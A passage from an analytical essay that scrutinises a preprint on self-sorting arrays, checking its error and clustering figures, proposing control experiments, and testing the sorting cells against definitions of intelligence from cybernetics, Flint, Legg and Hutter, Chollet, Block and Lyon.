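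The 3 swaps places with the frozen 2 rather than going round it, exactly as it would have done if the 2 had been working. Either of two neighbours can start a swap, so if one is frozen, the other still can. This is why Zhang and colleagues found no errors with one movable frozen cell.

The preprint's other figures for movable cells don't fit the rule. Two neighbours can remain in the wrong order only if both are frozen. Two frozen cells can never swap with each other, so they keep their original order. If the smaller one started on the left, the array sorts completely; otherwise, the run ends with the two side by side and exactly one error. Each case is equally likely, so the average should be 0.5 errors, but the preprint reports 0.8. Over 100 runs, that is 30 errors too many, far more than chance could plausibly produce.

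With three frozen cells the discrepancy is larger. The rule allows at most two errors in a run, when all three cells end up side by side in decreasing order, and the average should be 1. The preprint reports an average of 2.64, which is higher than the maximum.

Either the preprint misreports the results or the program didn't carry out the rule as described. Timing could be the cause, since each cell runs as a separate thread. In swisstackle's program, for example, a swap consists of two separate changes of position, and the lock protects only one of them, so two cells that act at nearly the same moment can end up with the same position. There is no evidence that Zhang and colleagues' program had this fault. Their conclusion that bubble sort tolerates movable frozen cells best doesn't depend on whether it did, because under the rule as described, bubble sort should have done even better than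 they report.

Selection sort did worse with movable frozen cells than with immovable ones, even though movable cells are less damaged. One, two and three movable frozen cells left average errors of 2.24, 4.36 and 13.24, compared with 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 for immovable cells. Movable cells probably do more harm because another cell can swap them into a distant position, and they can't initiate a swap to get back. It is harder to understand why adding a third movable frozen cell tripled the error. Given the problems with the bubble sort figures, it would be unwise to rely much on the 13.24 figure until somebody has repeated the experiment.

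The spare initiator also offers a simple reason why the cell-view bubble sort ended with fewer errors than the textbook version when frozen cells were movable. A central program that relies on one particular cell to carry out a swap has no substitute when that cell fails. Engineers would call the spare initiator redundancy, which is a useful form of robustness and doesn't require the array to backtrack.

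### A perfect score for radix sort

*Truth Bubbles* (2025), a programming notebook whose author line reads "Generated Analysis", applies the study's method to another algorithm, a radix sort, which orders binary numbers one digit at a time. This version starts with the most significant digit, so it first separates the numbers below 32 from the rest, then divides each group again.

The notebook gives the radix sort a delayed gratification score of 100%. This score is the share of drops in sortedness from which the array recovered, not the study's index. The array recovered from the only drop when undamaged, and from all five when two of its 16 elements were frozen. Yet only 60% of the damaged runs succeeded.

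The recovery score is perfect despite a failure rate of 40%, which suggests that it measures the wrong thing. An undamaged run always gets a perfect score, because any array that ends fully sorted has recovered from every drop along the way, whatever algorithm sorted it. The notebook also reports that the results were significantly better than random permutations, but any working sort would pass that test.

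*Truth Bubbles* lists many of its own possible biases, which is unusual for an enthusiastic replication. They include the small array, fixed positions for the frozen elements, and a measure of sortedness that may not capture the real complexity of the process. The paper raises the possibility that the patterns are "algorithmic artifacts masquerading as biological intelligence", produced by implementation choices and by the human habit of finding purpose in machines.

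The notebook's measurements are too unreliable to be much evidence either way. It gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. Its snapshots of a single array being sorted don't contain the same numbers; 14 is absent at the start but appears twice by step 40. The warning about scoring doesn't depend on these data, because it follows from how the score works.

### Experiments that could settle it

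The most direct control is to run the same array twice, once with a frozen cell and once without, with the cells acting in the same order both times. A program with one thread per cell can't guarantee that order, so the researchers would need a fixed schedule. They could then look for drops in sortedness that occur only in the damaged run and check whether any number reaches the far side of the frozen cell as a result. Averaging over different shuffled arrays mixes drops caused by the damage with drops that would have happened anyway.

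The researchers could test whether the index rises because frozen cells divide the array into shorter pieces. They could cut each damaged array at its frozen cells, let the pieces sort separately, and score them as one row with the frozen cells back in place. If the index rises as much as it does with real frozen cells, the shorter pieces explain the trend, and if it rises less, they don't fully explain it.

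Forbidding swaps that lower sortedness would also help. The ban would do some harm even without frozen cells, since 2 4 1 3 could never be sorted because its first swap would lower sortedness. But if drops in sortedness are a way of dealing with obstacles, the ban should do more harm when there are frozen cells than when there are none. Comparing the final number of inversions as well as the final sortedness would keep stranded numbers from being counted as sorted.

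All of these experiments would still use a single row, where neighbour swaps cannot move a number past an immovable cell. Zhang and colleagues say they plan to study sorting in two dimensions, which would be a much fairer test of Levin's claim. On a grid, researchers could build a short wall of immovable cells with open squares at either end and choose in advance which numbers belong on the far side. They could compare the rule with random swaps, and with the same rule on a grid without a wall. If numbers regularly moved along the wall, round its end and into their places, and did so more often than random swaps would explain, that would be a detour in James's sense. If they piled up against the wall, they would be behaving like his iron filings against the card.

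## Is the clustering of like cells a goal?

The clustering of cells that share an algotype is the study's best candidate for a goal that didn't come from a programmer, and Levin has based more of his argument on it than on the results with frozen cells.

### What happened in the mixed arrays

Zhang and colleagues tracked the aggregation value, the share of matching neighbours, while each mixed array of 100 cells sorted itself. They assigned the algotypes at random, so with two algotypes the value starts near 0.5. If all the numbers differ, it must also end near 0.5, because the final order depends only on the numbers. It rises in between. As a control, they labelled the cells as two types but gave both types the same rule. They averaged their results over 100 runs.

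| Mixture | Peak aggregation | When it peaked | Control peak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 42% of the way through | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 21% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 19% | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.62 | 22% | not reported | |

It seems odd at first that the control value climbs to 0.65 if the labels make no difference to how the cells move.

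Even with no trend, a run's aggregation values will have a peak well above their average, because the run passes through many arrangements and the peak is the highest value among them. In a single array of 100 cells, chance alone moves the value about 0.05 either side of 0.5, the same scatter as the share of heads in 99 coin tosses. The highest value among 10 unrelated arrangements averages about 0.58, and the highest among 40 averages about 0.61.

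Averaging the 100 runs before looking for the peak would remove nearly all of this. At any moment, the average of 100 control runs should lie within about 0.005 of 0.5, so the averaged curve would peak at 0.51 or 0.52. The control figures are far above that, so they must be averages of each run's own peak.

The preprint doesn't say how the researchers calculated either set of peaks, but one clue suggests they treated the mixed arrays in the same way. One caption puts the peak for mixed arrays at 60%, while the main text gives figures up to 0.72. These can both be right if the caption's figure is the peak of the averaged curve and the text's figures are averages of the separate peaks. In that case the last column of the table is a fair comparison, and bubble and selection cells cluster by about 0.07 more than chance, not the 0.22 found by subtracting 0.5. If the 0.72 came from an averaged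 curve instead, the real effect is larger than the table shows.

The clustering is real on either reading. The control peaks varied by only 0.04 or 0.05 from run to run. If the mixed arrays varied about as much, even the smallest difference in the table is several times what chance could plausibly produce over 100 runs.

The figure for all three algotypes is harder to use. According to the study, aggregation began at 0.5 "in all cases", but with three equally common algotypes, two neighbours match only a third of the time. A start of 0.5 would require roughly two thirds of the cells to share one algotype and a sixth to follow each of the others. If the true starting value was 0.33, the rise to 0.62 is the largest of the four, and suspiciously large. Even if every selection cell had separated from the rest, with bubble and insertion cells still mixed at random, the value would have reached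 only about 0.67.

### How a faster rule bunches its cells

Zhang and colleagues first considered the explanation that cells with a more efficient algotype reach their places first and form clusters, which the slower cells later split as they move in. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as either of the other two algorithms, so under this hypothesis clustering should be strong in mixtures that include selection cells and weak in those that don't, as the table shows.

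Six cells are enough to show the clustering. In the array below, *s* marks a selection cell and *i* an insertion cell. The algotypes alternate at the start and again once the numbers are in order.

| What moves | Array afterwards | Aggregation value |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4i 3s 6i 5s 2i 1s | 0 |
| 1 swaps with 4 | 1s 3s 6i 5s 2i 4i | 0.4 |
| 5 swaps with 6 | 1s 3s 5s 6i 2i 4i | 0.8 |
| 2 moves left past 6, 5 and 3 | 1s 2i 3s 5s 6i 4i | 0.4 |
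| 4 moves left past 6 and 5 | 1s 2i 3s 4i 5s 6i | 0 |

The cells compare only numbers. Selection cells all start with the leftmost place as their target and can jump there from any distance. No insertion cell can move during the first two swaps, because the numbers to its left are still out of order. So the selection cells gather on the left, and then the insertion cells move in among them.

The study calls the clustering "not something that can be predicted *a priori*", on the grounds that no rule reads a cell's algotype. But the algotype determines how a cell moves, and therefore where it is, so algotypes can easily affect the arrangement without any cell detecting them.

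Swap counts are a poor measure of speed, though, which matters for the bubble and insertion mixture. Those two rules need the same number of swaps, but the count doesn't show when the cells move. The mixture peaked 0.04 above the control, although equal swap counts would predict hardly any clustering.

The rest may arise because insertion cells, unlike bubble cells, have to wait until everything to their left is sorted. Until then, an insertion cell acts as a movable frozen cell, and bubble cells tend to leave movable frozen cells side by side when they are in the wrong order. In the array 3 2 1, suppose the 2 is a bubble cell and the other two are insertion cells. The 1 can't start a swap yet. Whichever neighbour the 2 swaps with, the 3 and the 1 end up next to each other, and the aggregation value rises from 0 to 0.5. The last swap of the sort puts the 2 back between them.

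So the researchers' hypothesis seems broadly right, provided "efficient" means starting to move quickly and being able to jump, not just using few swaps.

### When numbers repeat

Zhang and colleagues then asked what would happen if sorting didn't force the clusters apart. They filled the array with ten copies each of the numbers 1 to 10. The ten 5s have to go between the 4s and the 6s, but can be in any order among themselves.

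Clusters that included selection cells now lasted. Aggregation ended at an average of 0.65 for bubble with selection and 0.70 for insertion with selection. Bubble with insertion peaked at 0.63 when sorting was 13% complete, then fell. The researchers took this as support for the efficiency hypothesis, because selection sort's swap count differs from those of the other two algorithms.

They also say that both final values are higher than the highest values with distinct numbers. That is true for insertion with selection, at 0.70 against 0.69, but the other final value, 0.65, is lower than the earlier peak of 0.72. Levin told Solms on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that with repeated numbers the cells "cluster even more", but two of the three mixtures peaked slightly lower. The peaks were 0.69, 0.63 and 0.71, compared with 0.72, 0.65 and 0.69 with distinct numbers. The repeated numbers instead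 changed how long the clusters lasted.

Equal numbers never swap under any of the three rules, so once the ten 5s are together, they stay in the order they arrived. Selection cells tend to arrive first, and insertion cells, which can start moves only to the left, tend to join the group at its right-hand end. If every group followed this pattern perfectly, it would consist of about five selection cells followed by about five insertion cells. Unlike cells would then meet at 19 places, 10 inside the groups and 9 between them, and the aggregation value would be 80 ÷ 99, or 0.81. The study's value of 0.70 is almost two thirds of the way from chance to 0.81.

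The ceiling on clustering depends on how many copies of each number there are, which bears on the suggestion that clustering aims at a particular level. With 20 copies, the ceiling rises to about 0.91. With two copies of each number from 1 to 50, it falls to about 0.44, which is below chance, because the selection cell would come first in each mixed pair and the next pair would begin with another selection cell. A tendency for cells to sit beside their own kind would not be expected to push clustering below chance. Running the experiment with two copies of each number would take an afternoon and would separate the two explanations better than anything in the study.

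### Particles and cells that separate without attraction

Physicists have found many mixtures that separate even though their components don't attract their own kind. In *Field-driven dynamical demixing of binary mixtures* (2018), Nunes, Gupta and colleagues simulated the closest match to the distinct-number arrays, a mixture of two kinds of tiny spheres suspended in a fluid. The two kinds differed only in hydrodynamic radius, which determines how readily an external field moves them. If the radii differ enough, the two kinds separate for a time, but in any constant field they eventually mix completely.

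Particles that sink at different speeds separate in a similar way. In *Dynamical demixing of a binary mixture under sedimentation* (2018), the two kinds drew apart as they fell, and the layers at the bottom of the container preserved the separation. A group of ten 5s resembles these layers because it keeps the order in which its cells arrived.

Mixtures can separate even when nothing pulls the particles anywhere. *Binary Mixtures of Particles with Different Diffusivities Demix* (Weber, 2015) considered equal-sized particles that repel each other and differ only in how fast they wander. The slow ones gathered into a solid-like cluster surrounded by a gas of fast ones. But *Demixing in binary mixtures with differential diffusivity at high density* (2023) found that the particles stop separating when they are packed very tightly, and also don't separate in a model with no gaps between them.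 A sorting array has no gaps either, which weakens the parallel. Its cells get past each other by swapping places, and they have target positions, so the sinking particles are a better guide.

Similar-looking clusters can have different causes. *Emergence of Dynamical Anisotropy induced by Demixing in a Binary System* (2026) lists separation in shaken grains, colloids, collapsing polymers and magnetic spins, and notes that the small-scale dynamics differ among them. The physics shows that clustering doesn't require attraction, but it can't establish that an array clusters the way a colloid does.

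Biologists have long attributed the sorting of cells in tissues to differences in how strongly the cells stick together. *Collective Cell Migration* (2011) tested whether differences in movement alone could cause sorting. Its simulation began with motile and non-motile cells in a chessboard pattern, much like the alternating algotypes above, and gave all the cells the same surface properties. Once the motile cells pushed hard enough to move, the two populations separated. Strandkvist, Juul and colleagues (2014) made the two populations physically identical and found that they still separated when each cell's motility depended on its surroundings.

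Strandkvist and colleagues' model resembles one by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Nielsen, Gade and colleagues (2015) adapted directly to cells in *Schelling model of cell segregation based only on local information*. Schelling imagined households from two groups that move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. A mild preference, such as not wanting to be heavily outnumbered, can produce neighbourhoods far more divided than anyone wanted. People often cite this as a precedent for the sorting result, but it is only a partial one, because Schelling's households notice and care which group their neighbours belong to. Sorting cells do neither, so the array is an even clearer example of groups separating without anyone choosing it.

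Living cells can separate through movement as well. In *Eph-ephrin-mediated differential persistence as a mechanism for cell sorting*, Bothe, Lardet and colleagues (2025) grew two engineered lines of human kidney cells together. When a cell of one line touched a cell of the other, it kept going in the same direction about three times as long as usual, at the same speed. After 200 minutes, about 80% of a cell's neighbours were of its own line. In a control with identical cells dyed two colours, the figure stayed around 50%. Contacts between unlike cells lasted 10–25% longer than contacts between like ones, so like cells were not clinging together, though the clusters might suggest it. Unlike the cells in the sorting arrays, however, these cells can tell the two lines apart.

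The older models also weaken the study's claim to novelty in biology. Zhang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, theirs is the only model that implies a prediction about mixing the stem cells of two flatworm species. That particular prediction may be new, but the general idea behind it, that cells can form separate patches without different adhesion molecules, was more than a decade old.

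### The argument for a hidden drive

Levin agrees that the rules produce the clustering, so these points would not trouble him much. On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he argued by analogy with psychiatry. A patient can sincerely explain an action and leave out a motive that an observer detects in the pattern of behaviour. In the same way, someone could list every step of a sorting algorithm and miss a tendency that appears only when the cells run it.

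The repeated-number experiment is the best support for this argument. A researcher can find out what an animal would do if left to itself by removing the constraint and watching. Zhang and colleagues compare their experiment with work on biobots, living constructs that cells build when researchers free them from the influence of their usual neighbours. Sorting eventually destroys the clusters when the numbers are distinct, but it need not when numbers repeat, and the clusters with selection cells remain. One would expect this result if clustering were a drive that a stronger drive normally overrides, but equally if the clusters were a deposit left by the sorting process.

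Levin asked Friston whether cells could prefer neighbours of their own algotype because such neighbours are more predictable. Solms independently suggested the same idea when he heard the results on another episode of the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He said that a neighbour that works by your own principles behaves as you expect and demands less work. The thought that human prejudice might have the same root sent "a chill down my spine". Levin said that he had taken a couple of months to reach the idea and called it a perfectly reasonable explanation.

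It is unclear what a sorting cell would find predictable. It reads its neighbours' numbers, but a bubble cell's number is no easier to guess than a selection cell's, since the researchers assigned algotypes at random. A neighbour's future moves might be easier to guess, but the cell has no means of predicting them. Levin told Solms that his team was testing how many interactions cells have before they cluster, in case they need time to "realize that this one is just like me". Bubble and insertion cells keep no trace of past interactions, so they can't get to know each other over time. In the six-cell example, the selection cell numbered 5 joined the other selection cells after comparing itself with each of them once.

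Surprise minimisation should predict something even if it only describes the array. It most naturally predicts that bubble and insertion cells will also prefer their own kind, since they follow different rules. But these cells clustered least of all, and they did not stay clustered when repeated numbers would have let them. A defender could reply that the two rules behave so similarly that neither kind of cell surprises the other. In that case, the difference in how the cells move explains the clustering, and surprise adds nothing to the explanation.

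Friston suggested, more modestly, that each algorithm might lower a different quantity, or that they might all lower the same one in different ways. The second possibility is correct if the quantity is the number of inversions, which none of the three rules ever increases.

Later in his conversation with Solms, Levin proposed letting some cells see further or push harder than others, to see whether new structures would form. "Right now, everybody's equal", he said. But in the mixed arrays, selection cells can already move much further in one swap than the others. His team had already run an experiment close to the one he proposed, and it produced clustering.

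Goldstein noticed that clusters shorten the description of the array and asked whether self-organising systems tend to minimise that length. Clustering saves much less than sorting does, which bears on the question. Listing 100 random algotypes takes 100 bits, and listing them at the highest reported aggregation value, 0.72, takes about 86. Sorting the numbers saves the roughly 525 bits needed to record their starting order. When the numbers are distinct, the 14-bit saving from clustering disappears before the run ends.

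An array with repeated numbers could have kept its clusters and shortened its description further. If every second group of equal numbers had its algotypes in reverse order, like cells would meet at the boundaries between groups, and aggregation would reach about 0.90 without disturbing the sort. The arrays stopped at 0.65 and 0.70. Their descriptions do get shorter, but nothing suggests that reaching the shortest one is a goal.

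### Breaking up the clusters

The study's definition of a goal doesn't require a preference or exclude a mechanical cause, so clustering could be a minimal goal even if the efficiency hypothesis is right. The clusters would only have to re-form after someone broke them up, and Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that tested this.

For arrays with repeated numbers, the result follows from the rules. Suppose a sorted array has five selection cells followed by five insertion cells among its 5s, and somebody shuffles those ten cells. All ten hold the same number, so no rule lets them swap, and the clusters stay broken. If somebody instead exchanges a 5 with a 7, the numbers are out of order, and the cells can move to correct them. The array therefore repairs its order but not its clusters, even though clustering had the most freedom in these arrays.

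Answering the question for an array that is still sorting requires an experiment. A researcher could pause a run when aggregation peaks, randomly reassign the algotypes among the cells, and let the run continue. If like cells attract each other, aggregation should climb back towards its earlier level. If clusters form because some cells start moving earlier than others, they should re-form only as far as the remaining movement allows, and hardly at all late in the run.

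On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Friston proposed another test: add noise to the numbers so that the array never settles, then see whether the clustering persists. This wouldn't reveal why clusters persist, since perpetual random motion maintains clusters without any attraction in Weber's mixtures.

One of the study's experiments may come close to this. Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that sort in increasing order with cells that sort in decreasing order, starting from a sortedness of about 50%.

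| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | Final sortedness, scored for increasing order |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.73% |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.31% |

Neither side prevailed completely, but each result favored one of them. Bubble cells had the advantage over both other types, and selection cells had it over insertion cells. Selection sort's small number of swaps let its cells get ahead in the earlier mixtures, but didn't make them the strongest competitors here.

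The final aggregation values in these arrays, this time with distinct numbers, were all above their starting level of about 0.5. A caption in the study says that the arrays reached a point after which nothing changes, while the discussion describes a balance in which single cells can still move. The rules do allow endless movement. If a bubble cell 1 that sorts upwards is to the left of an insertion cell 2 that sorts downwards, the 2 swaps to the front, the 1 swaps back, and this repeats forever. Two cells with the same rule and direction can't get into this loop, because any order that suits one suits the other. That may be why like neighbours outlast unlike ones.

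If cells do keep moving in these arrays, the arrays are the best place to look for a goal of clustering. A researcher could scramble the algotypes after aggregation levels off and see whether aggregation returns to the same value. If it reliably did, clustering would qualify as a minimal goal on the study's own terms, and a pair of cells with conflicting sort orders would be enough to explain it.

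## What different definitions of intelligence say about a sorting algorithm

Researchers could apply several definitions of intelligence to a self-sorting array besides the study's version of James's. These other definitions lead to sharply different conclusions, even about the cell-view bubble sort, which has the simplest rule of the three algorithms.

### Is the sort really open-loop?

The idea of a minimal goal comes from cybernetics. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified behaviour by how an object responds to its surroundings, regardless of its internal structure. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

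Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They argue that not all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition, and a roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it is steered by negative feedback, with its behaviour "controlled by the margin of error" between its present state and its goal. A snake striking at a frog has no such feedback, because nothing the frog does can change the strike once it has started.

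Zhang and colleagues call their cells' rules open-loop, which would group the cells with a snake that can't correct its strike once it begins. But cells following the bubble sort rule compare values before they swap, so they respond to errors.

These are the same errors the researchers score, since a bubble cell moves only when it belongs to a pair that counts towards the monotonicity error. In 3 1 4 2, that error is 2, and two pairs are ready to swap. No cell adds up the errors, but the cells in an undamaged array keep moving until the total reaches zero.

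The array therefore has feedback, in up to 99 separate pieces, but no step uses the total. Zhang and colleagues seem to mean this by "open-loop", since they explain the term by saying that no step checks whether a move had the desired effect. Correcting the label makes the array a little more like the tadpole, which has closed-loop control. It also makes the result less surprising, because Zhang and colleagues thought it significant that an open-loop system sought a goal, and engineers build feedback into machines to make them reach goals.

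So the bubble sort meets the 1943 standard at its lowest grade. Rosenblueth and colleagues put an amoeba there too, because it follows a source without anticipating where it will go next. However, they reserve purpose for active behaviour, in which the object supplies its own energy, and classify a bird's soaring as passive. The cells run on the computer's power, so they qualify only if the computer counts as part of the system.

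### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a small set of targets, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at the right answer. In most code, by contrast, overwriting a variable usually does nothing, produces a wrong answer or crashes the program.

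The cell-view bubble sort qualifies easily, since no reshuffling can put an undamaged array beyond recovery.

The textbook version may not meet Flint's definition. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the program stops checking the end of the array that it has already sorted. On 3 4 1 2, the first pass gives 3 1 2 4, and the program no longer checks the last position. If someone then swaps the 2 and the 4, the program finishes at 1 3 4 2. The cells would keep comparing the 4 with the 2 and put them in order. Flint's definition therefore distinguishes between two programs that most programmers would call the same algorithm.

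Flint suggests three ways to compare optimising systems.

- *Robustness* is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. Reordering the numbers never harms the array, but freezing a single cell does. With one immovable cell at a random place, only about one starting order in 5,000 still leads to a fully sorted array, because the frozen cell must already be in its proper place with only smaller numbers on its left.
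- *Duality* is how clearly a part that does the optimising stands apart from what it optimises. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic and a growing tree is not. The cell-view array resembles the tree on paper, but Flint insists on analysing the physical system. In the study that system is one program on a computer, and the numbers sit in its memory much as they do in the textbook version.
- *Retargetability* is how small a change gives the system a new target. Reversing the comparison makes the array sort downwards, and one edit is enough because all the cells run copies of the same code. To make a tree grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells.

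The array is more retargetable than the tree but much less robust, since a tree can regrow after someone cuts through its trunk. These measures don't combine into a single score. Flint also distinguishes goal-directed agents from the wider group of optimising systems, and counts trees only as optimising systems. The bubble sort can likewise meet his definition of an optimising system without being an agent.

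### One goal in one environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and V is its expected total reward, between 0 and 1, in the environment μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

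We can treat the bubble rule as an agent that observes whether two neighbours are out of order and chooses whether to swap them. The rule does perfectly in an environment that rewards increasing order, but as badly as possible in one that rewards decreasing order. It never changes its behaviour because it ignores reward.

Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but objected that this "limits each agent to just one goal". They instead supply the goal through rewards, so the agent has to learn which actions are rewarded. One of the simplest agents they discuss keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action in each situation, and usually repeats the action that worked best. If each good swap were rewarded, this agent would soon learn to sort in ascending or descending order. They rank it above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose universal intelligence they call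 "very low" because it can only play chess.

The bubble sort must score very low for the same reason, but it might still score higher than Deep Blue, because sorting is much easier to describe than chess. If describing chess takes even 100 bits more, perfect sorting carries about 10³⁰ times the weight of perfect chess. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on many environments but rejects that justification.

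Nobody can check the ranking exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

### Skill without learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the test differed from its training.

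Chollet distinguishes an *intelligent system* from the *skill program* it produces. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games would be an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game would be a skill program, with a fixed ability. Bubble sort fits the description of a skill program, and the intelligent system was whoever worked out its rule.

Chollet's formula gives each task a term that can be simplified to:

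generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

All three quantities compare lengths of programs. *Priors* are the share of the shortest solution that the system contains at the start. Bubble sort starts with the whole solution, so its priors are 1. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system gains in training, which is 0 for bubble sort. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing given both the starting system and the simplest answer to the training examples. This is also 0 because nothing is missing, so the term is 0 ÷ (1 + 0) = 0.

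Chollet counts the ability to handle new situations within one task as part of the skill program. That would include the array's ability to handle orders it has never met and that no programmer could list, which a defender might cite as evidence of intelligence. His stricter measure of generalisation also discounts whatever the developer has built in. Otherwise, he argues, developers could reach any level of performance by building in enough knowledge.

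*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) separates the amount of useful structure in a system from how efficiently the system adds to it. Under its definition, a system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency but "not zero intelligence". That seems right for a chess champion who no longer improves. But the champion acquired those skills by learning, whereas the array never learned anything, so on this view it has some intelligence only if structure that somebody else put there counts.

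### A table with 24 rows

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a system's intelligence depends partly on where its good performance comes from. He imagined programmers recording every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. A machine searches the recordings for one that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would answer anything sensibly, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply.

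A lookup table for sorting four different numbers needs only 24 rows, one for each order the numbers can be in. The machine compares each of the six pairs once, and the results identify the row. For 30 52 7 11, the row lists the positions "third, fourth, first, second", which gives 7 11 30 52.

A table can imitate the cells more closely if each row gives the next step instead of the final order. In such a table, 3 4 1 2 leads to 3 1 4 2, then 1 3 2 4, then 1 2 3 4. A machine that keeps consulting it recovers from any reshuffling and even reproduces the cells' delayed gratification. Anyone who judges only by how four undamaged cells behave has to reach the same conclusion about the table as about the cells.

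Block would probably see some difference between his machine and the sorting cells. His programmers wrote down each reply in advance, but nobody wrote down the sorted version of each array for the cells. But a cell's rule is itself a tiny table, in which the cell swaps if the pair is out of order and otherwise stays. Anything more has to come from applying the rule repeatedly as the neighbours change.

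Block says his machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with abstract principles of problem solving and learning, though he wishes he could say more about it. Bubble sort does depend on an abstract principle, that a list is sorted if no two neighbours are out of order, but only the programmer needs to know this. Block also uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, so he would be unlikely to apply it to the array.

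*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. This reply works well for sorting, whether or not it works for conversation. The table has no row for five numbers, while the cells sort five as readily as four. The table could be extended to 120 rows for five numbers or 3,628,800 for ten, but it would still fail on a longer array. An outside observer can therefore tell the rule from any finite table by varying the length of the array as well as its starting order.

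### Needs and representations

Pamela Lyon, a leading advocate of basal cognition, ties cognition to life. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) quotes her definition, which covers the mechanisms an organism has for becoming familiar with, "valuing, and interacting productively with features of its environment" to meet its existential needs, the most basic of which are survival, growth and reproduction.

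The array has no such needs. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food will starve, but an array stuck at 4 3 2 1 lasts as long as one that reaches 1 2 3 4. Bubble cells also can't become familiar with anything, because they keep no record of earlier encounters.

If a programmer deleted any cell that stayed out of order for too long, sorting would help the cells survive, although their rule would be the same. Lyon's definition would still exclude them because they aren't organisms. *A Matter of Time* (2026) offers a measure that multiplies a system's viability by the skill it gains, then divides by the data, energy, development and time required. The cells would still score zero because they would gain no skill.

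Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa instead require representations whose meaning nobody else has assigned. Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise three conditions from Adams's later work.

- The system must represent objects or states of affairs. A cell's 3 can stand for a nose, but only because the researchers decided that it should.
- It must be able to represent the same thing under different aspects. In 3 4 1 2, the number 4 is also the largest number, but a cell can't take account of one description without the other.
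- Its representations must be capable of being false. If someone overwrites a 3 with a 7, the array puts the 7 where a 7 belongs, and only an outsider who remembers the 3 can call this a mistake. A faulty comparison that puts 4 before 1 is a better candidate, but "smaller" still depends on how somebody chose to encode the numbers.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that living tissue has basic forms of these features. In flatworms, a stable electrical pattern determines how many heads the animal will grow if injured. That number can differ from the number of heads the animal has now, and researchers can rewrite the pattern. This is a fair answer for flatworms, but it doesn't apply to the array, which has no stored representation of the finished order that could differ from its present order.

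### Does a low bar let everything in?

An obvious objection is that a definition that counts a sorting algorithm as intelligent would count nearly everything else as intelligent too. Two simpler systems show how far this is true.

| Definition | Ball in a valley | Table of next steps, used repeatedly | Cell-view bubble sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: purpose with feedback | No | Yes, if the computer counts | Yes, if the computer counts |
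| Flint: optimising system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter: success in many environments | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Chollet: efficient learning | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Block: the right internal process | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Lyon: meeting an organism's needs | No | No | No |
| Adams and Aizawa: representation | No | No | No |

"Nearly everything" is an exaggeration. Flint's definition, the most generous one here, excludes billiard balls, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. It also excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push, and a bottle cap, which keeps water in but doesn't bring back a molecule that has escaped. The objection still has some force, because the two definitions that admit the bubble sort also admit the table, and one admits the ball. A bare "yes" doesn't distinguish any of these from a team of builders,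 whom Flint also counts as part of an optimising system.

Zhang and colleagues would answer that intelligence is a spectrum that must have a low end, and that placing simple systems there doesn't trivialise intelligence, just as saying that ice has a temperature doesn't trivialise temperature. Flint likewise describes a "continuous gradient" from a ball in a valley to a robot that can lift the ball over a barrier.

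Treating intelligence as a spectrum, like temperature, is a good answer to anyone who demands a sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent things, but it doesn't establish that a sorting algorithm has any intelligence. Chollet also thinks intelligence is a spectrum, and he would give the algorithm a score of zero. The comparison with temperature also depends on having a way to measure it. With a thermometer, people can tell that ice is colder than steam and by how much, but without a measure of intelligence, attributing "minimal intelligence" to the array only classifies it as intelligent.

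A strict definition also has risks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like ability. It warns that existing systems may trivially meet definitions based on performance, while definitions based on acquiring skills may measure only aptitude for a particular kind of puzzle.

### Measuring how much

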